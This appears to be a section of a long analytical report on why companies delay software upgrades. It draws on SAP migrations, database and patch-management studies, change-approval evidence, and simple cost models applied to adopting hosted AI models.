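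The amount of work probably explains part of the delay. Respondents to Holland's survey named adapting their own custom code as the biggest challenge, and Facebook's engineers likewise spent years porting their own changes to MySQL 8.0. DSAG's chairman, Jens Hungershausen, also blames complicated systems, a shortage of skilled staff, competing projects and tight budgets. But a long project doesn't explain why so many companies had not even bought a licence by the end of 2024. Some may have expected SAP to extend the deadline again. When SAP moved the date in 2020, ASUG's chief executive, Geoff Scott, warned customers not to treat the change as a reprieve. Those who postponed their decision anyway have since gained another option for staying on their old software longer.

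Waiting can also make the move harder. Holland estimates that 20,000 to 25,000 SAP customers still have no S/4HANA licence, and he expects a shortage of consultants over the next two to three years as companies try to finish. A company that allows itself enough time could still finish late if many others start at the same time and need the same consultants.

Interest in AI may now be speeding up migration. In Holland's survey, the end of maintenance was still the most common driver of migration strategy, at 38%. But among outside events that had affected companies' plans over the past year, SAP's announcements about AI ranked higher than the deadline. If AI is having this effect, an attractive new capability can hasten an upgrade after years of warnings have failed to. However, the respondents belong to an SAP community and may follow such announcements more closely than other customers.

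Some companies started using AI before they moved to the new system. In DSAG's survey, 43% of companies had used AI in some way. Of those, 77% had other suppliers' AI products in production, and only 3% had SAP's. Hungershausen says old or heavily customised systems have limited the use of SAP's AI features. A slow upgrade of a company's central system can therefore delay AI in the work that depends on that system, while employees elsewhere in the company already use another supplier's AI.

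### When a customer can stay on an old version

A customer can stay on old software only if the vendor keeps supporting it or the customer can run it without support. SAP ECC customers have had both options. *Compatibility Packs in SAP S/4HANA* (Schmidthals, 2026) explains that a traditional software licence typically gives a permanent right to use the product, though maintenance ends with the maintenance contract. Under a cloud subscription, the right to use the software also ends with the contract.

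A company can have old software on its own servers and staff who can maintain it, but still need the vendor's permission to keep using it. SAP let S/4HANA customers keep using about 100 packages of old ECC functions for a limited time. For most packages in systems outside a cloud contract, that right expired at the end of May 2026.

A company that uses a hosted AI model usually depends on the provider to keep the old version running. A company that has downloaded a model's weights is more like an ECC customer. It could keep using the same model for years without any promise from the developer, as long as its licence lasts and it can maintain the surrounding software.

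It is unclear whether any AI provider sold a comparable multi-year promise in late 2026. Red Hat supports its operating system for ten years or more, but its terms for Enterprise Linux AI, its platform for running AI models, are less generous. It expects customers who want fixes to upgrade to the current version, and it copies critical fixes to older versions only on request and at its own discretion. Those terms cover a software platform rather than access to a particular hosted model. Large customers of the main AI companies may also have negotiated longer commitments in private.

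## Testing, compliance and change approval inside a company

A company can install a new version of a database in a single night, but the work before and after takes months. The company has to find out what the upgrade might break, get suppliers to support it, collect evidence for auditors and get approval. Running the software on the supplier's servers removes only some of this work.

### One upgrade, step by step

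A hypothetical listed insurer keeps its claims in SQL Server 2016 and decides to move to the 2022 version. It has six regional databases, and forty applications read from or write to them. One application pays claims, another takes card payments, and a third supplies figures for the published accounts. Any durations given for this example are illustrative guesses.

The database team begins by listing the forty applications, with the owner and supplier of each. This can be difficult because, as Evans points out, big companies often don't know exactly how many pieces of software they have.

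The team then asks each supplier to certify its application for SQL Server 2022, which means confirming that the application works with that version and agreeing to help if problems arise. An insurer that upgrades without this certification may get no help from the supplier if claims payments stop.

Regression tests check that what worked before a change still works after it. Testers run the same past claims through both versions and compare the payments, reports and error messages. They can start testing one application while the suppliers of others are still deciding.

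Meanwhile, someone writes the rollback plan, which covers how to return to the old version, who can order the return and how late. Restoring the previous night's backup is simple but loses every claim entered since, so the plan must include a way to recover those claims.

The team next tries the upgrade on a full copy of a live database. A small test database can show whether a program works, but not whether the real migration will take two hours or twelve. The team also practises the rollback, then takes the results to the people who approve changes. Once it has permission, it waits for a maintenance window, an agreed period when the database may be offline. It then begins a staged rollout, upgrading the smallest region first and, if nothing breaks, one more region each week.

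| Step | Illustrative duration | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| List the dependent applications | 4 weeks | 1–4 |
| Obtain suppliers' certification | 12 weeks | 3–14 |
| Run regression tests | 10 weeks | 7–16 |
| Write the rollback plan | 2 weeks | 13–14 |
| Trial on a full copy | 2 weeks | 17–18 |
| Obtain approval | 2 weeks | 19–20 |
| Wait for a maintenance window | 3 weeks | 21–23 |
| Upgrade one region a week | 6 weeks | 24–29 |

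The durations add up to 41 weeks, but the project takes 29 because the first four steps run partly in parallel. From the trial onwards, each step needs the result of the one before. Hiring more testers would help less than expected, since they can't finish until the slowest supplier has answered. If that supplier takes six weeks longer, the project finishes six weeks later.

Companies often forbid changes around the end of the year, which can delay an upgrade further. Suppose the insurer starts at the beginning of June and upgrades its first region in the second week of November. If it then forbids changes from mid-November until early January, the other five regions wait seven weeks, and the project ends in February after 36 weeks.

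Even so, the work itself probably explains only a small part of the lag in the SQL Server figures. The median server in Brent Ozar's spring 2026 data was about three and a half years behind, roughly six times the length of this project. Real projects can take much longer, as Facebook's did, but many companies evidently let most of the lag pass before they start.

### Why testing grows with complexity

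With forty applications, the insurer needs at least forty sets of tests. Applications also pass data to each other, and a fault may appear only when two of them work together. Ten applications can form 45 pairs, and forty can form 780. Most pairs never interact and nobody tests them all, but someone has to work out which ones need testing.

A larger number of applications also makes a clean first run less likely. Suppose each application has a 95% chance of passing its tests the first time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them pass is then:

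- with 10 applications, 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%
- with 40 applications, 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

After a failure, the team has to fix the fault and repeat any tests that the fix could affect. So the insurer should expect at least one round of repairs, even though almost every application is sound.

Customisation adds another kind of work because no other company runs the insurer's own changes, so none can report a fault in them first. With the standard product, the supplier can test once for thousands of customers, and any of them may report a fault before the insurer encounters it.

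Administrators have good reason to test updates. Li, Rogers and colleagues surveyed 102 system administrators in the United States in autumn 2017 for *Keepers of the Machines* (2019). Of the 98 who answered a question about faulty updates, all but two had encountered one. Most said this happened infrequently, but 36 reported problems every few update cycles and six reported them in most cycles.

Problems with a patch may surface only after its release. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) follows two Microsoft patches that had no known issues at release. Administrators then reported problems in online communities, which led to several further fixes and changes to the official guidance. A company that waited a few weeks could learn from those reports without breaking its own systems, but the reports depended on others installing the patches early.

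In the survey by Li and colleagues, 83 of the 102 administrators said they tested updates. The most common method, which 43 described, was to update a few machines first and watch for trouble. One let updates "bake" on unimportant machines for more than a month. About a third used dedicated test machines or a testing team, and many of those also staggered the rollout, presumably because a test environment never quite matches the real one. Ten did no testing. One of them had so many different environments that each update would have needed testing a dozen ways.

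Staggering an update takes little effort, but it can leave the last group of machines waiting for weeks or months. Companies tend to put the production systems that matter most to the business in that group, even when those systems would benefit most from the update.

### What holds up patches in practice

The most detailed record of patching delays comes from Australian hospitals. In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022) studied a state health agency and the American multinational that patched the agency's 1,500 servers. They analysed the minutes of the two organisations' joint meetings from October 2016 to May 2021 and observed 66 of those meetings.

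The agency's timetable for a monthly patch was brisk:

| Phase | Planned deadline |
|---|---|
| Retrieve the patch | within 2 days of release |
| Scan, assess and prioritise | by the end of week 1 |
| Test | by the end of week 2 |
| Deploy | by the end of week 4 |
| Resolve problems afterwards | by the next monthly cycle |

Of 232 completed tasks in the meeting minutes, 132 took longer than allowed and 57 did not. The researchers excluded the rest, for instance because they were duplicates or had no end date. Each task was one line in a spreadsheet, and many lines recorded a problem that somebody had already raised, so these figures don't mean that more than half of all patches were late.

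Some overruns were very long. Replacing old versions of Internet Explorer on a group of servers should have taken a week but took 11 months. More than two months after the task began, the agency had still not approved the contractor's quote. Several weeks later, according to the minutes, someone still needed to confirm that approval, and the contractor had not yet supplied a list of the affected servers.

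Dissanayake and colleagues identified nine kinds of cause. Most delayed tasks had more than one, and the researchers counted 417 instances. Poor coordination between teams, customers and suppliers accounted for 24.9% of them, and late information or other inputs for 16.8%. Other causes included complicated or faulty patches, inadequate tools, too few skilled staff, internal approvals, and the difficulty of taking a hospital system offline.

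The deployment phase accounted for 54% of the delayed tasks, while testing and post-deployment checks accounted for 15% each. But the longest delays, averaging 3.6 months, occurred in testing and vulnerability assessment.

Much of the deployment trouble came from restarting machines. A patch often takes effect only after a restart, and some patches needed several, which could take longer than the usual four-hour window. Once, in May 2017, the team had finished only 72.9% of the planned installations well into the morning and had to arrange two more windows. Another time, according to the minutes, someone suggested moving a server's window by six hours because a backup was slowing the patches down, but the business side had still not replied five weeks later.

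The study counted how often each cause appeared, so a cause that delayed a task by a day counts the same as one that delayed it by months. It also covers only one partnership in one country, where using an outside contractor made coordination harder. A company that patches its own machines might lose less time between teams. Still, staff from both organisations who attended a presentation of the findings agreed with them, and one said that getting new patches tested and approved within a week was always a challenge.

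Li and colleagues found similar obstacles across a wider range of employers. One administrator complained of being unable to install the latest version of platforms such as Java because makers of software built on them lagged at least one or two releases behind. Another blamed delays mostly on managers who would not approve the work. A third worked for a company that would not pay for tools to automate it. The researchers recruited participants mainly through Reddit and a professional conference, and many answers came from open-ended questions, so the counts are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

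The administrators also treated security fixes differently from new features. While 97 regularly installed security updates, only 63 regularly installed other kinds. One explained that "new features mean new problems". A new AI capability is a feature, so companies may put it off even when they install security patches quickly. But the administrators' job was to keep machines running, and a sales director might have been keener on new features.

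### What a company must show again after a change

Regulations often require a company to show that a system does its job and that the company controls changes to it. They rarely specify, for example, which version of a database to run. When the system changes, some of that evidence goes out of date. How much the company must replace depends on the industry, and many companies do more than they have to.

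**Financial reporting.** The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of listed companies to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. If the insurer's database feeds its accounts, an auditor will want to see who authorised the upgrade, what the company tested, and whether the reports still produce the right figures. The Act does not require a committee to vote on each change, though Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* notes that companies sometimes set up such committees to comply with it.

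**Payment cards.** Businesses that handle card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. After upgrading a system that handles this data, they need a record of the approval and the security tests, and they must confirm that protections such as access controls still work. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, from a research programme at Google Cloud, names the card standard as an example of a framework that requires segregation of duties, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change. The report argues that a colleague on the same team can do this in an ordinary code review, provided the company records it. A company that sends every change to senior managers is therefore doing more than segregation of duties requires.

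A drug manufacturer has to validate the computer systems it uses in production, which means documenting that each one is fit for its purpose. In the European Union, the rules are in Annex 11 of the guide to good manufacturing practice. A proposed revision, reproduced in Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, requires companies to make any change in a controlled manner, expressly including changes to the platform and operating system. That wording would clearly cover a database upgrade.

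The revision of Annex 11 was not yet law in 2026. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail. The existing version, from 2011, already requires controlled changes, but it lets a manufacturer decide how much validation to do based on a documented risk assessment. If an upgrade affects only how a system stores its data, the rules may not require repeating every test from the original installation.

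For medical devices, the main duty falls on the manufacturer. In the United States, the maker of a device that needs official clearance must apply again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Replacing Windows 10 on a hospital scanner can therefore mean certifying the scanner again, although US regulators don't normally need to review a change that only strengthens a device's security. A hospital can't decide for the manufacturer whether a change needs review. If it upgrades a scanner's operating system on its own, it may end up with a configuration that nobody has certified, so it is sensible to wait for the manufacturer even when the upgrade would be harmless.

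American banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. In April 2026 the main banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on such models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank generally validates a model before first using it, and the timing and extent of later checks depend partly on the frequency and scope of changes. The same principles cover models from outside suppliers, even when the supplier keeps the code secret.

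A database upgrade does not count as a model change under this guidance, because its definition of a model excludes software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank may still rerun its models to check that they receive the same data. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Full revalidation after every minor change would therefore be the bank's own decision.

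The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use these systems. For now, banks have to choose their own controls for them, so one bank may approve a new AI model in days while another spends months on the same decision, without either breaking a rule.

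People who approve upgrades have reason to be more cautious than the rules require. If an upgrade goes badly, everyone can see who approved it, whereas the harm from upgrading a year late is spread across the company and may never appear in any report. One administrator told Li and colleagues that they would be fired if they installed updates before convincing management.

Compliance requirements can also make companies upgrade faster. Another administrator in the same survey had to install updates within 5, 10 or 30 days, depending on their severity. Esben Dochy of Lansweeper told Computer Weekly that smaller businesses were slower to leave Windows 10 partly because they faced less compliance pressure. A regulated company may therefore upgrade sooner than an unregulated one when its old version loses support, but later when the new version only adds features.

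### Change boards and freeze periods

A change board, or change advisory board, is a group of managers and specialists that reviews proposed changes to a company's live systems. Members check that the team has tested the change and can undo it, and that it won't conflict with other work. If the board meets every two weeks, a proposal that arrives at a random time waits a week on average, and another two weeks if the members send it back with a question.

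During a freeze, a company allows only urgent changes, usually because a failure would be especially damaging or too few staff are available to repair one. In the hospital study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a freeze from 15 November to 3 December 2019 overlapped with one hospital's planned patching, so the teams moved November's patches to December and cancelled the December round. Members of the contractor's team spent 15 to 20 hours a month rearranging schedules when patches missed their normal dates.

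Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined how well such controls work by analysing more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Only 1.6% caused an incident. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports rates of 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency ones. On these figures, major changes made up less than a tenth of the total but caused nearly a fifth of the incidents.

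Change boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards provide much assurance. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports its suggestion that they may act more like "flight control", keeping changes from interfering with each other. A high approval rate is weak evidence of how much assurance a board provides, because a strict board may discourage teams from submitting poor proposals. The low failure rate for emergency changes is also hard to interpret, because they receive less review but may be small fixes to single faults.

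The best-known evidence against change boards comes from DORA, which by 2019 had surveyed more than 31,000 professionals over six years (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019). It groups respondents by four measures: how often their teams release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes fail, and how quickly the team restores service afterwards.

In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that more approvals slow the process, which leads teams to combine their work into larger releases that fail more often. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the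 top-performing group, so some of the harm may come from confusion about the process rather than from approval itself.

The figure of 2.6 is less striking than it looks because two of the four measures are about speed, and waiting for approval slows a team almost by definition. The finding on failures is more informative, since boards exist to prevent failures. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the same result from DORA's earlier work, that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and had no correlation with the failure rate.

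But the survey was a snapshot, so it can't show whether the approval boards or the failures came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If companies with fragile systems are the ones that create boards, a board could prevent some failures and still appear to make no difference. The researchers also recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and acknowledge that the sample probably consists of organisations already familiar with modern software delivery methods. The failure rate also counts every failure equally, whether it is a misplaced button or a lost day of payments.

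The main argument for keeping some form of approval is the severity of the incidents that changes can cause. According to Simmons & Simmons, changes were the root cause of 7.4% of customer-facing incidents in the FCA's data, but of 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high severity. If a review costs a company $20,000 in delay and staff time and catches one in ten of the changes that would have failed, then at the 3.8% failure rate for major changes, the company would spend roughly $5.3 million on about 263 reviews to prevent one incident. That expense is justified if the typical incident stops a bank from paying salaries, but not if it is a faulty web page.

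The FCA also reported that changes were more successful at firms with strong governance and risk management. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not. The evidence favours reviewing the few changes that could do serious harm and letting automated tests and colleagues handle the rest. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still gives boards a role in coordinating teams and in business decisions that trade speed against risk.

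DORA's preferred remedy, making small changes often, is less useful to the imaginary insurer. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the higher failure rate of major changes partly on the difficulty of breaking them into smaller pieces. A company that writes its own software can release one feature at a time, but Microsoft supplies SQL Server 2022 as a whole. The insurer can upgrade a few regions at a time, but each region still gets all the changes at once.

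Many firms release changes far less often than daily. Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that most of the firms in the review changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter. Over 90% of the firms still relied on some old technology, which was associated with more failed and emergency changes.

### Which causes remain when the supplier hosts the product

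If the insurer had used a database on the supplier's servers instead, it could have skipped the project steps that exist only because it owns the machines. It would still have needed the steps that help it pay claims correctly and answer to auditors and customers.

| Step | Why the insurer does it | With a hosted product |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing servers, installing, restarting | It owns the machines | The supplier does it |
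| Trial of the migration on a full copy | It carries out the migration | Mostly disappears |
| Maintenance window | Its machines must go offline | Shrinks or disappears |
| Listing dependent applications | A fault could spread to them | Remains |
| Suppliers' certification | It needs help if an application fails | Remains for connected applications |
| Regression tests | Wrong results would harm customers | Remain |
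| Approval and compliance evidence | It answers for the outcome | Remain |
| Staged rollout | It wants to limit the damage from a fault | Remains, if the supplier allows it |
| Rollback plan | It needs a way to keep working | Remains, but depends on the supplier |

In the illustrative timetable, the trial and the wait for a maintenance window take five of the 29 weeks. Removing them would still leave a project of nearly six months if the insurer kept every other step. The hospitals would probably gain more, because restarts and patching windows caused so many of their deployment problems, but it is hard to say how much more. Some of the coordination that Dissanayake and colleagues recorded was about agreeing when to take systems offline. Hosting would remove that part, but teams would still need to agree on who checks the result.

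A company that moves to a hosted AI model is in a similar position. It has no servers to restart, so a new model version could in principle reach it overnight. But it still has to check the new version's work, and someone has to accept responsibility if that work is wrong. Automated tests can shorten the checking considerably, but they do less to speed up the decision about responsibility, especially for an agent that keeps changing after approval.

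Hosting can also make the remaining steps harder, because the customer may not know exactly what has changed. According to HSF Kramer's summary, the FCA's review listed incomplete visibility of third parties' changes among the practices that contribute to failure. Workshop participants suggested that firms' contracts specify how suppliers must announce changes and explain their likely effects. With enough notice, the insurer could then start testing before the new version arrived.

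## When upgrading pays and when waiting does

The insurer's upgrade took a little over half a year, a small part of the lag in Brent Ozar's figures. Much of the remaining lag is probably due to companies choosing to wait, or never making a decision at all. A company that puts off an upgrade keeps its money for now but forgoes whatever the newer version would have earned or saved. How long it should wait depends on how those two amounts compare.

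### A simple model

Suppose each upgrade costs a company c dollars, including testing, staff time and an allowance for things going wrong. Suppose also that the vendor improves the product steadily, so the loss from running an old version grows with time. One year after its last upgrade, the company is losing money at a rate of g dollars a year, after two years 2g, and so on.

If the company upgrades every T years, its loss starts at zero after each upgrade and climbs to a rate of gT just before the next one, so it averages gT/2. The upgrades themselves cost c every T years, which is c/T a year. Together:

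average yearly cost = gT/2 + c/T

A longer interval raises gT/2 and lowers c/T. The total is lowest where its slope, g/2 − c/T², is zero, which gives:

T = √(2c/g)

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. One column might describe a heavily customised database and the other a fast-improving hosted AI model.

| | Database | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each upgrade (c) | $400,000 | $20,000 |
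| Growth in the yearly loss per year of delay (g) | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Cheapest interval (T) | √16 = 4 years | √0.08 ≈ 0.28 years, or 3.4 months |
| Average yearly cost at that interval | $200,000 | about $141,000 |

Using the same reasoning for both, a company would upgrade the database every four years and the AI model more than three times a year. A long record of slow database upgrades may only mean that c was large compared with g, so it doesn't show that companies are slow by nature.

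The interval T is proportional to the square root of c/g, so it changes less than the ratio does. Between the two columns, c/g falls by a factor of 200, but T falls only by a factor of 14. Halving the cost of the database upgrade would shorten its interval from 4 years to 2.8.

Upgrading the database at the wrong interval also costs little. If the company upgrades it every eight years instead of every four, its average cost rises from $200,000 a year to $250,000. If it upgrades the AI model every four years, as it does the database, it pays about $1 million a year, seven times the minimum. Companies can therefore afford to be careless about when they upgrade their databases, and some of the recorded lag is probably carelessness. They would have a much stronger reason to notice the same mistake with a fast-improving model, but they might not notice it quickly.

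The model can also be used to estimate g from the observed lag. If the median server in Ozar's data was about halfway between upgrades, the typical interval was roughly seven years, and c was about 25 times g. For a $400,000 upgrade, g would be only about $16,000. That is plausible for a database that already does its job, as Gatz's MySQL users felt theirs did. But because a wide range of intervals costs nearly the same, the observed lag is only a rough guide to what the companies stood to lose.

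The model treats c as fixed, but an upgrade often gets harder the longer a company delays it. If each extra year of delay adds the same amount of work, the best interval does not change, because the company does that work at the same yearly rate whenever it upgrades. Only the part of the cost that is the same for every upgrade gives the company a reason to wait, and MySQL's rule against skipping a long-term series removes much of that reason. If the work grows faster than the delay, as it may when the people who understood the old system leave, the company should upgrade sooner than the formula indicates.

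### What compulsory approval adds

Suppose a bank's rules require six months of review for every new version, and the reviewers take one version at a time. The bank then cannot upgrade more often than every six months, even if the formula gives a shorter interval. This limit does not affect the database, which already had a four-year interval. For the AI model, it lengthens the interval from 3.4 months to 6 and raises the average cost from $141,000 to $165,000 a year.

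The delay from the review adds a larger cost than that increase. A version that has spent six months in review is already six months old when the bank installs it, so the bank is always at least half a year behind. This adds half of g to the yearly cost, or $250,000 for the AI model and $25,000 for the database. That brings the AI model's yearly cost to $415,000, almost three times the minimum.

An approval process can therefore look harmless for decades and become expensive when the product starts to improve quickly. Managers then have a reason to shorten it, and many could, because companies often review changes more heavily than regulators require. Where a regulator requires a fixed period, T cannot fall below it, however much money is at stake.

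### Waiting for something better

Vendors release versions at intervals, rather than in the smooth stream of improvements the simple model assumes, and customers often have some idea of what is coming. In 1976 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that expectations about the timing and importance of future improvements strongly influence buyers. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested that argument with data on user firms and found support for it.

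*Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) models a firm that expects a series of improvements but does not know when they will come. The firm should buy the best available technology once the gap between that technology and its own passes a certain threshold. It also revises its expectations over time. After a long period without an advance, a product it had passed over can become worth buying, because there is less reason to wait for a successor.

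Balcer and Lippman also claimed that the threshold rises when technology is changing faster. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found a mistake in their proof and gave a numerical counterexample, so in theory faster progress does not always make firms wait for a bigger gap before upgrading.

Even when the threshold rises, the wait can get shorter because the gap also widens faster. In the simple model, if the database upgrade still costs $400,000 but g rises from $50,000 to $200,000, the company tolerates a loss rate of $400,000 a year before upgrading, up from $200,000. It reaches that point after two years instead of four.

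A small calculation shows when waiting for a particular release makes sense. Suppose a company expects a better version in w years and intends to move to it regardless. Today's version would earn b dollars a year more than the one the company has. Installing it costs c, and may also add an amount d to the cost of the next move. Adopting today's version pays if:

b × w > c + d

If b is $120,000 a year and the next version is four months away, today's version can earn $40,000 before the company replaces it. If installing today's version costs $20,000 and d is zero, the company gains $20,000 by adopting now. But if staff would build tools around it that later cost $30,000 to take apart, the company does better to wait.

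The quality of the next version affects this condition only if adopting today makes that version harder to reach. Otherwise, the company gets the next version whether it adopts now or waits. The extreme case is a three-year contract with no exit. In that case, d includes everything the company could have gained by switching during those three years, so the faster the technology improves, the more the company gives up by signing.

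Rapid progress therefore shortens delays when a company can upgrade again later for about the same price, and lengthens them when upgrading now would make the next upgrade more expensive or impossible. More frequent releases can also lead a company to skip a version. If the next version in the example were six weeks away, today's would earn only about $14,000 before then, so the company would skip it and still be only weeks behind.

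Economic theory supports waiting when a purchase is hard to reverse. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of the theory, describes models in which a firm can adopt only once or a limited number of times. Such a firm should hold out for a better technology than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would recommend, because adopting uses up a chance it could have saved for later. Economists call the value of keeping that chance an option value.

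Hoppe's main example of delay is the basic oxygen furnace, a much better steelmaking method that dates from 1949. The first major American producer adopted it in 1964. The furnace accounted for 12.2% of the country's steel capacity by 1968 and 80% by 1980. One explanation in the survey is that firms waited for the furnace to mature. A steelmaker that builds a plant is committed to it for many years, so buying an early design is an expensive mistake. A company that uses a hosted AI model can reverse its choice much more easily.

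Switching to a new AI model may have hidden drawbacks. In some of the economic models in Hoppe's survey, skill with an old technology can become a barrier to adopting a new one, because practice makes people more efficient with the old technology and their skills don't carry over. A team that has spent a year learning how one AI model behaves would lose some of the benefit of that practice by switching, even if the switch takes an afternoon.

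Competition usually pushes firms to adopt early rather than wait. When the first adopter gains more than the firms that follow and takes business from its rivals, each firm has a reason to move first. Hoppe notes, however, that if quality keeps improving, a firm that enters later with a better version may have the advantage.

### How much an AI company's customers lose by waiting

For AI, the most important quantity in the formula is g, and the best-known measure of progress could easily be mistaken for it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's original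 plot showed horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons of individual models could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

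But the trend is measured in hours of human work, while g is measured in dollars and differs from one company to the next. A company might use a model to sort complaints that would each take a clerk four minutes. If its current model already sorts them correctly, a new one that can handle week-long programming projects is worth almost nothing extra for that job, so g is close to zero. A software firm with a backlog of week-long projects might lose a lot by staying on the old model.

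In a January note, METR (2026) gave several reasons not to treat the horizon as a measure of value. Companies can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't necessarily double the amount of automation, since a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to sort out. METR had also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. OpenAI found no correlation, in a set of freelance programming jobs, between what a job paid and how often the model succeeded at it.

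Equal multiples of an AI time horizon are not equally difficult to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent pace more impressive, because current models are well past the easier range.

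The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Naam estimates that the trends implied horizons 33 to 41 times longer than those the models reached on real tasks at an 80% success rate. The exact multiples are uncertain because he extrapolated from another index. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not change the pace of improvement, but Naam argues that the gap is growing.

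A company can estimate its own g more directly by running the old and new versions on the same sample of its work and estimating the difference in dollars. Suppose the new model came out six months after the one in use and would save a further $120,000 a year. The annual loss from keeping the old model has grown to $120,000 in half a year, so g is $240,000. With an upgrade cost of $20,000, the company should upgrade about every five months. The test takes a few days if somebody has already collected the sample. It covers only the work the company does now, so it misses any new uses that a better model would make possible.

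### Using AI to make upgrades cheaper

AI also affects c, because much of the work in an upgrade is changing and testing code. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (Ziftci and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to replace 32-bit IDs with 64-bit ones throughout a very large codebase. Software located the places that might need changing, a language model proposed edits, and automatic checks filtered them before engineers reviewed the result.

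Over twelve months, three developers completed 39 such migrations, comprising 595 code changes. The language model generated about three quarters of those changes. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand.

That estimate relies on the developers' memory of previous projects rather than on a comparison group. The task also suited automation well, since it repeated one kind of edit many times and Google had extensive tests to catch mistakes. But the models Google used are now far out of date, and if METR's trend is even roughly right, a current model could do much more of the same work.

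AI shortens the upgrade interval more when code makes up more of the cost. If changing code accounts for half the cost of the $400,000 database upgrade, and AI halves that part, c falls to $300,000 and T falls from 4 years to about 3.5. If AI did all the coding for free, T would still be 2.8 years. To bring the interval below a year with g unchanged, a company would have to cut the total cost to under $25,000, which would also require spending less on testing, supplier negotiations and approvals.

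AI can help with testing too, and agents could plausibly take over much of the paperwork. The code changes in Facebook's move to MySQL 8.0 would have been well suited to AI. The insurer would benefit less, because it would still have to wait for its suppliers' certification. Those suppliers can also use AI, but the insurer can't control when they do.

Cheaper upgrades would make the old lags a weaker guide to both future database upgrades and AI adoption. Those lags come from a period when people did nearly all the upgrade work by hand, so they may overstate how slowly the same companies will upgrade their databases in future.

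### Security patches

In the cases so far, the losses from waiting have grown smoothly, but delaying a security patch can cause sudden losses. Once a flaw is public, attackers can exploit it at any time, so an unpatched company may lose nothing for months and then a great deal in one night. Patching on the first day is also risky because the patch may be faulty.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this dilemma into a rule. As a patch ages and other people install it without trouble, the chance that it contains an undiscovered fault falls. Meanwhile the chance of a break-in rises. If the labour of installing the patch is negligible, a company should install it as soon as:

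chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it ≤ chance of a breach × cost of recovering from the breach

One study estimated how often patches fail by examining 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public list of security flaws. Patches existed for 112 of the flaws, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the warnings about those 20 came within 17.5 days of the patch's release, although one took 500 days. The risk dropped most noticeably by day 10 and day 30, so the study suggested those as good times to patch.

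If a breach would cost a company five times as much as a bad patch, and a new patch has an 18% chance of being faulty, the company should patch at once when leaving the hole open carries more than a 3.6% risk of a breach. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later modelled the same choice as a trade-off between keeping data confidential and keeping systems available. A company that could survive a day offline but not a leak of its customers' records should patch earlier than one in the opposite position.

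The recommendation to wait 10 or 30 days rests on only 20 faulty patches. It also considers only the risk of a faulty patch, because Beattie and colleagues had no good figures for the chance of a breach, which varies from site to site. If attackers now act faster than they did in 2001, the right delay is shorter than the study suggests, and for a serious flaw on a public website it may be zero.

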